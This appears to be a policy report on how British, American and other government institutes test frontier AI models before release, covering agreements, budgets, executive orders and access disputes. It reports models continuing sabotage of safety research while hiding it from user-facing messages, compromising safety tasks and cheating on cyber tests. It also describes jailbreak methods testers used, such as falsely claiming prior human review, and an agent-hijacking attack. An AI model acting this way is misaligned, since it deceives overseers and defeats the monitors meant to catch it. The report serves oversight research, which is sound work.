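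A footnote defines a company's home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that is the United States. The British institute, which had done the most to prepare for testing these companies' models, qualified only as one of the "other bodies". The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments took part in assessing their models, so a company could keep this promise by reporting that none had.

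The American agreements of August 2024 are much clearer. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from OpenAI or Anthropic before and after public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements covered only these two companies and, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, were not legally binding either.

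### The British institute

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The taskforce had £100 million for its first two financial years. It became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and "priority access to top models".

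The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the new institute is not a regulator, is not responsible for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system safe. The institute's founders hoped that its tests would inform decisions by companies and governments and give early warning of the worst risks.

Ministers later planned to give the institute a basis in law. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, summarises a reply to MPs in which the government said this would strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers, so even the planned law might not have let it require developers to submit models. In July 2025, when an MP asked about compulsory testing before release, the minister Clark promised AI legislation (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three months later another minister, Narayan, still described the institute's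 testing as voluntary (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

In October 2026, Britain announced a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Its published mission does not include testing models before release, though its name could easily suggest otherwise. The lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in computing, model credits and technical support. If ministers asked the lab to assess those companies' models, it would be assessing the work of its largest backers.

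### The American institute

The Commerce Department set up the US institute as a result of Biden's executive order. It placed the institute inside NIST, an agency known for measurement and technical standards. The institute had no power to require developers to provide models for testing. Trump rescinded the order but kept the institute, which has since been renamed twice.

The US center for AI safety now receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget of around $80 million, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At $1.9 million for one laboratory trial of novices, the center's whole annual budget would pay for only five. This split in funding is odd because most of the leading developers are American, and under both the Bletchley and Seoul texts a company's own government has the first claim to test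 its models.

### The European Union and other countries

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, through its AI Office or outside experts, to check whether a company is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require the company to provide access and can fine a company that refuses. But a company does not need to pass a Commission test before it releases a model.

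The office took years to acquire these powers. In December 2023, Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that officials in Brussels expected the office to take two to three years to become fully functional, whereas the British institute could already run tests. The estimate was about right, since the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Britain was able to start testing earlier because it didn't wait for a law, but this meant companies could refuse to be tested.

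Japan and Singapore also had institutes by May 2024, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to build an international network for safety research. Canada and South Korea launched institutes that November, when the network first met. Singapore had already agreed to develop testing tools with Britain. At Bletchley, governments planned to share test results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be in use. These results may be the most useful part of the cooperation for smaller countries, because those that cannot afford their own testers could at least learn what others had found.

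China signed the general declaration at Bletchley but did not take part in the session on testing. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always meant to limit that session to like-minded countries with a history of security cooperation. He added that Chinese and western AI companies served separate markets. The second reason no longer holds, because anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models. UK AISI can test these models without the developers' permission, but only once they are released.

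Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Clifford, who said he was not an expert, thought China's controls were much stricter than western ones, partly because the state restricts speech. Strict control of speech is little evidence of how well officials test whether models can help with weapons or hacking. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, and its home government under them is China's.

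### Did the companies give early access?

In February 2024, within months of the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that companies were urging the British institute to work faster. According to China Daily, people close to the companies said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the institute's tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice.

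Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the report. Anthropic had already released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public.

The companies had not violated the published statement, which contains no promise of access. They could also have argued that a particular model was not part of the "next generation" that the statement covered. But Sunak, Donelan and Clifford had all described an agreement to test models before release, and Clifford had told Parliament that all nine companies had signed up to it. A company that thought the ministers were exaggerating had five months to say so, and those that Politico approached did not deny that there had been an agreement. Most likely, the companies and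 the government had agreed on the general idea but never settled the details. If so, the companies went against the spirit of what they had agreed, and the ministers had presented an unfinished deal as a finished one.

In its *Fourth progress report* in May 2024, the AI Security Institute said it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. It mentioned only one such model, which is consistent with Politico's account. The same month, MPs asked the government to list every model the institute had tested before release, any changes that followed and any model it had been unable to access. They also wanted the government to name companies that refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The government eventually replied that many of the details were commercially sensitive.

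Access had improved by November 2024, when the British and American institutes published results from their first parallel pre-release tests of a model, as reported in MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. UK AISI's count of more than 30 models combines tests before and after release, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often the institute tested a model before release.

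Google DeepMind, the exception in Politico's story, had cooperated before but did not give UK AISI early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. TIME confirmed this in August, in an article quoted in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. U.K. lawmakers argued in an open letter that Google had violated the Seoul commitments by releasing the model without key safety information, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

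The case against Google is fairly strong on publication, because Google had promised to report publicly on its models and to explain whether governments took part in assessing them. A complaint about access would be weak, because the Seoul text left outside evaluation to companies' judgement and Google's home government is the US government.

Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. The minister answered that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it can test (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

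This is hard to accept for a model already on sale, because confirming after release that the institute had tested it would tell a competitor very little. A list of tested models would mainly embarrass the companies missing from it, and an institute that depends on their goodwill has good reason to avoid that. Without a list, Parliament cannot check whether the companies are keeping the promise that ministers announced in 2023.

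### The case for a government tester

Some tests require classified information that governments hold. Before the summit, Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, Tech Monitor reported. The argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, but many tests of hacking and virology need no classified information.

Another argument for testing by public bodies is that companies should not be "marking their own homework", as Sunak put it. Clifford gave MPs the example of OpenAI, which spent about six months testing GPT-4 before release, when it had no serious competitor in chatbots. Once it had rivals, every month of testing would be a month without customers. A public institute loses no sales if it takes longer or reports something unwelcome.

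A government institute may still face other pressures. The British institute's parent department also wants to attract AI companies and jobs to Britain, and the institute must recruit from a very small field. Donelan told MPs that people said the true experts could fit into one train carriage, so anyone qualified would probably have ties to the industry. Hogarth worked unpaid and had agreed to sell his relevant shareholdings. When an MP asked whether the department would publish its leaders' outside interests, its most senior official said it would follow the normal rules for civil servants. The MP concluded that Parliament would have to take the department's word for it. In the United States, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could expose the institute's findings to political influence.

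Governments also need to know what a model can do, because they write the rules and have to deal with an epidemic or a major cyberattack if one happens. Officials who learn this in advance can warn hospitals or power grid operators, even if the company changes nothing. Of the arguments for government testing, this one depends least on the company's cooperation after the test, but the institute must get the model early enough for a warning to be useful.

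### The case against

Some critics doubt that governments can test models adequately. A company has more staff and computing power than either institute, and it knows its own model far better. An institute with $10 million a year has to choose a few tests and leave the rest to the developer. These limits are a stronger reason for governments to specialise in what companies cannot do, such as tests that require secret information, and to check a sample of the companies' other results, than to stay out altogether.

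A government that collects details of unreleased models also becomes a target for spies and criminals, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns about the American arrangements of 2026. Testers can reduce the risk of leaks by using a model on the company's computers, without holding its weights. But their questions may then reveal secret government knowledge to the company, which is why Britain negotiated over what companies could do with the testers' inputs.

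Companies complain most about delay. According to CIO Dive, technology executives and some of Trump's advisers objected to an American proposal for reviews of up to 90 days. The objection has some force because open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tests, and a three-month review would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead. Defenders would have less time to use the better model before attackers got a comparable open one. A review of two or three weeks would use up far less of the lead, but it would leave no time for slower, more informative studies.

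A government test can reassure people more than it should. UK AISI's founding paper states that its evaluations are not "a pass/fail test", but few customers will read it. They are more likely to hear that the government tested a model and assume it passed. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme can miss problems because a major developer may decline to take part or the review may be too short.

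Making the tests compulsory would cover the developers who decline them, but it could make the false reassurance worse. If no company could release a model without a government test, people would reasonably treat every release as officially approved. The EU partly avoids this by giving officials the power to test a model without making its release depend on the result. That power is useful only if the AI Office has enough skilled staff and uses it soon enough to matter.

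## What does a government institute do with a model before release?

A government test before release begins with an agreement, because neither the British nor the American institute can require developers to provide a model. The developer gives the institute some form of access, and the institute runs its tests in the time left before launch and tells the developer what it found. The public learns some of the results, usually after the model is on sale.

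CAISI, known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST. Some covered leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or say how many of the evaluations took place before release.

### What the testers get

CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, but it did not explain what had changed (Desmarais, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*).

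Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Anthropic also gave testers the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and live classifier scores, which showed at once whether a change to an attack had helped.

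OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so testing with this kind of access can find flaws quickly but is a poor measure of how long an outsider would need.

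CAISI also gets regular feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, the group of specialists from other agencies. In the 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, similar specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. People who defend government networks are better placed than others to say whether the skill a model shows in solving such puzzles would matter in a real attack.

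Some testing can take place in classified settings, but NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations did.

### From practice tasks to a report

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their procedure in a joint technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran the model on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that had unfairly held the model back, such as a confusing prompt. They fixed those problems, ran the full set of tests, checked the results and wrote them up. The separate practice set matters because repeatedly adjusting prompts on the real test would inflate the score.

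OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that they changed the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but faults remained after the first full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

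For hacking and programming tasks, the institutes turned each model into an agent by running it in a loop. Their software sent the model a description of the task and a record of its steps so far. The model proposed an action, and the software ran it as a command on an isolated virtual machine and added the output to the record. In the American hacking test of o1, this continued until the model found the answer or had produced 100 messages. Each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges, which gives two possible scores:

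- Pass@1 = average share of challenges solved in a single attempt
- Pass@10 = share of challenges solved at least once in ten attempts

o1 scored 35% on the first measure and 45% on the second. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

The institutes say only that they had access for a "limited period". They said that more time and money would have supported firmer conclusions, and that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, which is another reason to think the scores were too low.

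Both developers received the initial findings before release. The public received them 28 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 13 days after that of o1.

### The joint tests of 2024

UK AISI had already examined the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that Jackson quotes. But in November and December the British and American institutes published detailed results together for the first time.

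NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The table shows each new model's score beside the best score among its comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
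|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46%, or 36% in NIST's summary | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of the gaps are small. On the public hacking challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13, one fewer than the best comparison model. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography puzzles that no other model solved, and this was the only clear sign of a new ability in the o1 test.

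The second row contains an unexplained contradiction. The technical report shows o1 matching the best comparison model on the British hacking challenges, but NIST's summary shows it ten points behind.

The comparison scores are also hard to reconcile. Both tests used the same versions of the four older models, yet the best of the four scored 47% on general reasoning in November and 58% in December. The institute must have changed its tasks or methods, or left a model out of the first comparison. Whatever the reason, readers can't compare the two reports to see how fast AI was improving.

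In biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in most categories, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools. UK AISI also tested biology but published none of those results for either model, so the public has the least information about the risk that worries developers most.

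The institutes also tried to break the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most of the American tests, and UK AISI could routinely get around them. Both reports state that the results do not show whether a model is safe or fit for release, so Anthropic did not go against the institutes' advice when it released the model.

### Flaws that developers repaired

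By 2025 the institutes were spending more of their time on safeguards, and developers were fixing the flaws the institutes found. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, then attacked the released product and found two new security flaws. It first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

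UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biology safeguards from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would attack again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some led to software changes and others to further training of the classifiers.

Government testers got past an early Anthropic classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. It redesigned its safeguards in response to another attack, a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations, because a patch would have stopped only that version.

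The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which flaws to describe, and they had reason to favor flaws they had already fixed. But UK AISI endorsed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and the details are specific enough to show that the tests changed products, in some cases before release.

Safeguards have improved unevenly since. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. AISI had still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. By the end of the 2025 work with OpenAI, a universal attack on the biology safeguards required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they succeeded.

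The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol were much weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) discloses that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. That speed is less alarming than it sounds because the testers had inside information. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as writing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones, so the repairs cannot have added much to its confidence.

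### What UK AISI found in the models of 2026

The same system card gives the results of UK AISI's hacking tests. Sol solved 95% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, a difference within the margins of error. Sol completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally likely to complete the range, a gap at least that large in Sol's favour would occur about 3.5% of the time.

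In ten attempts, Sol never finished a comparable range with antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least a small, weakly defended company network if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

The institute now tests behaviour as well as ability. It gave Sol research tasks in AI safety to see whether it would sabotage them, and found no confirmed cases. It then placed Sol partway through work in which sabotage had already begun. Sol actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, and in 76% of those cases its reasoning mentioned the sabotage but its messages to the user did not. A monitor that reads only a model's messages would miss the sabotage in such cases. In separate tests, UK AISI found that monitors with access to Sol's reasoning were much more reliable than those with access only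 to its actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 did worse. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, highlights UK AISI's finding that the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The ratio means little without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less worrying than one from 5% to 35%. A company decides how prominently its own documents present a government's findings, and Simula objects that Anthropic placed this and other setbacks beneath a reassuring headline.

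UK AISI publishes some findings itself, and they do not always match the system cards. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of the institute's cyber test runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. OpenAI's card gives 12% for Sol and 15% for GPT-5.5. The figures may come from different sets of runs. In both sources, the two models try to cheat in more than one run in ten, but it is unclear which cheats more.

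The American results are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on CAISI's and UK AISI's cyber evaluations. The cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.6 card has results from UK AISI and from Irregular, a private security lab, but none from CAISI.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

An institute can test an open-weight model after release without an agreement with its developer. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in 14 languages. According to NIST, the institutes thought two of the three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models, but their aim was to practise testing together.

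Later tests dealt more directly with national security. CAISI published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The AI Security Institute compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on hacking tasks, and from this estimated that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

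Testers have more freedom with these models. They can run them on their own computers, so secret test questions never reach the developer, and they can retrain them to stop refusing requests. They don't have to finish before a launch date, and they can publish criticism without worrying about losing early access.

But the results come too late to affect the release, and since nobody can recall the model, the institute can do little except warn those who might have to defend against it. It also learns less about how the developer built the model and which weaknesses the developer already knows about.

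### Can a government test hold back a release?

An institute that finds a serious problem can tell the developer, alert other officials and, in some cases, publish its findings, but it cannot order a delay. The best-documented effect of its tests is that developers repair their safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. No publicly documented case shows an institute's finding stopping a release altogether. CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, but the developers may have held them back for their own reasons.

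Other parts of government have more power than the institutes, and the US government used that power in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the order reportedly came after Amazon, rather than a government institute, discovered a jailbreak. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The government lifted the order after Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

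Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That description sounds much more like a licence than anything in the 2024 agreements.

GPT-5.6 is the closest thing to a release delayed by a government test. On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners and postponed the wider release because the government had asked for time to evaluate it first. OpenAI released it to the public 13 days later, on July 9. Nobody has published a test result that explains why the wait ended then.

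OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes the company as caught in the period after the government had announced a plan to evaluate new models but before it had said how the plan would work. A 13-day delay is reasonable if the testers learn something useful, but it is harder to defend when the developer doesn't know in advance what the test covers or what counts as passing.

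Britain has no comparable leverage over American companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected American organisations could use the model, but that was also true of Mythos 5, which UK AISI did test. A few weeks before the refusal, the institute had published its account of Mythos 5 attacking real targets during a cyber evaluation, though nobody has shown that the two are connected. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and other companies, and Mythos 5.1 was released on schedule.

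## Who tests models for the US government now?

Two parts of the US government assess new models. A small institute in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models under agreements with individual developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, leads a separate, classified assessment of models' hacking ability. Developers take part in both voluntarily. Six companies have also promised President Trump that they will hire outside auditors, who will work for the companies rather than the government.

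### From Biden's order to new agreements

After Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, developers no longer had to send the government the results of their safety tests. The institute and its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place, so it could still test those companies' models before release.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI that June, dropping "safety" from the title. The new name fitted what the Congressional Research Service describes as a wider shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

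The administration became more interested in testing after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met twice with technology companies and trade groups about the security risks of such models, as Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office also discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI systems that federal, state and local governments planned to use.

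CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, raising the number of developers whose models it could test before release from two to five. According to Axios, its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic now follow directives from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI action plan. Meta was not among the five.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The president came close to signing an order with a much longer testing period. On May 21, hours before the planned announcement, he postponed a draft that would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, CyberScoop (2026) reported. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which allows up to 30 days. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with five steps:

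1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with help from other agencies.
2. The NSA director decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing reaches that level.
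4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1, the government could have access from August 2, two months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply.

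The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to check reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. If a new model finds a flaw in widely used banking software, the clearinghouse could help distribute a fix before the model's general release. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

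The order covers only hacking. A model that could help a novice make a virus would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. General-purpose models often improve at many things together, so the hacking threshold may catch most of those that matter for biology. It would miss specialised biological tools, which may have no hacking ability. CAISI could test those under a separate agreement, but the companies that have signed one are mainly developers of general-purpose models.

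CAISI was already testing unreleased models before Trump's AI cybersecurity order. The order added a role for the NSA, a threshold for deciding which models need attention, and a limit on how long the government's early access lasts. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, therefore overstates the change when it calls the order the administration's "first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation".

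The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. But developers thinking of refusing still have to consider what else the government might do. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so severely that Anthropic had to suspend both. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. Developers may well take part because they fear harsher measures, which would make the scheme more effective but less voluntary than it looks.

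Officials had until August 1 to finish the testing framework, and a White House official said they met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House announced this on August 3 without releasing the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. The official also gave Rozen no immediate details of how the government would report results. A developer can ask whether its own model is covered, but its customers have no published standard they can use to check.

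### Secret tests and outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order states the first role more clearly than the second, but the Federation reads it as giving the director both. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it warns that no outsider has both the expertise and the access to catch errors. For example, if the benchmark left out a kind of attack that models were quickly getting better at, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold without any outsider noticing.

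The Federation also criticises the lack of public criteria for trusted partners. Without them, a small bank can't tell whether it qualifies, and the public can't tell whether officials chose a partner for its importance or its connections.

The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to check the benchmark. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials with clearance would still make the final decision. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

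Outside assessors of this kind would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. They would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and already has contracts with them. The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. The centres could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance, leaving only disputed cases for the 30 days when a model is available.

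The case for keeping the test tasks secret is strong. If developers could see them, a model might learn the answers in training. OpenAI feared this had happened with ExploitBench. Realistic tasks may also use unfixed software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. Even describing the threshold precisely could let a developer train a model to score just below it.

None of this justifies hiding the criteria for trusted partners. The Federation's main proposal would also still be possible, since an assessor with clearance could examine the tasks without publishing them.

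### The dispute over British access

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason the White House gave: "because they're American companies".

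The security argument supports a delay while American organisations repair their systems. A claim based on nationality could be made indefinitely, because OpenAI and Anthropic will still be American companies when they finish their next models. This claim resembles the idea of a "home government" in the Seoul commitments, but those commitments also let companies choose other evaluators.

Even a short delay could prevent British testing before release. If a company has five weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and American officials use 30 days, UK AISI has five days left. That might be enough for automated tests, but not for the repeated rounds of finding and fixing weaknesses that have improved companies' safeguards.

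*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (Kommersant, 2026) cites a Politico report that the companies did not object. It also reports that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 after the request. This would help explain why UK AISI did not test that model before release, but the order of events is unclear. On September 25, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the move as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so at least one refusal may have come before the White House's request.

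On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let American developers give Britain early access to their models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the Telegraph is right, companies can cooperate with UK AISI without offending the administration, though cooperation is still voluntary.

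The original request would also have had a downside for the United States, because American users benefit as much as British ones when UK AISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before launch. The administration reasonably wanted to see models with powerful hacking abilities first, but it could have asked the two institutes to test them at the same time.

### A testing center without a permanent director

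CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the government hired one and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Chris Fall was director by early May, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, but he resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

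The center had also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. A temporary pause could be sensible while agencies work out what is classified, but the Associated Press found that the center was still not publishing three months after officials finished the testing framework in August.

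The pause is hardest to justify for models that anyone can download. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the Journal's report and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST published on May 1. Publishing such an evaluation does not put early access at risk, and American companies deciding whether to use the model could learn from the results. Some technical details might need to stay secret, but the government could publish a summary without them.

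In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, The Information reported. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, the Associated Press described an informal reporting arrangement with a White House office, which may be part of the same change.

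Critics fear that the center will lose its independence as a result. The White House also negotiates with AI companies and wants the American industry to stay ahead, so it has reasons to dislike an alarming finding. Officials could soften such a finding or never release it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in this role.

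Others think the center could gain influence and perhaps funding by working more closely with the president's staff. A White House official told The Information that the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The argument about influence has some force because the Commerce Department has only a consulting role under Executive Order 14409, while Cairncross is one of the officials the NSA director must consult about the threshold. Staff who report to him may have a better chance of influencing that decision than they had at the Commerce Department.

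Both views could be right, since the center might have more say in private but be less able to contradict the administration in public. So far, the evidence for a loss of independence is stronger, because officials stopped the center's public reports months before the planned move. Clear signs of the promised benefits would be a much larger budget and a permanent director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so at least one company it tests sees it as more than a nuisance.

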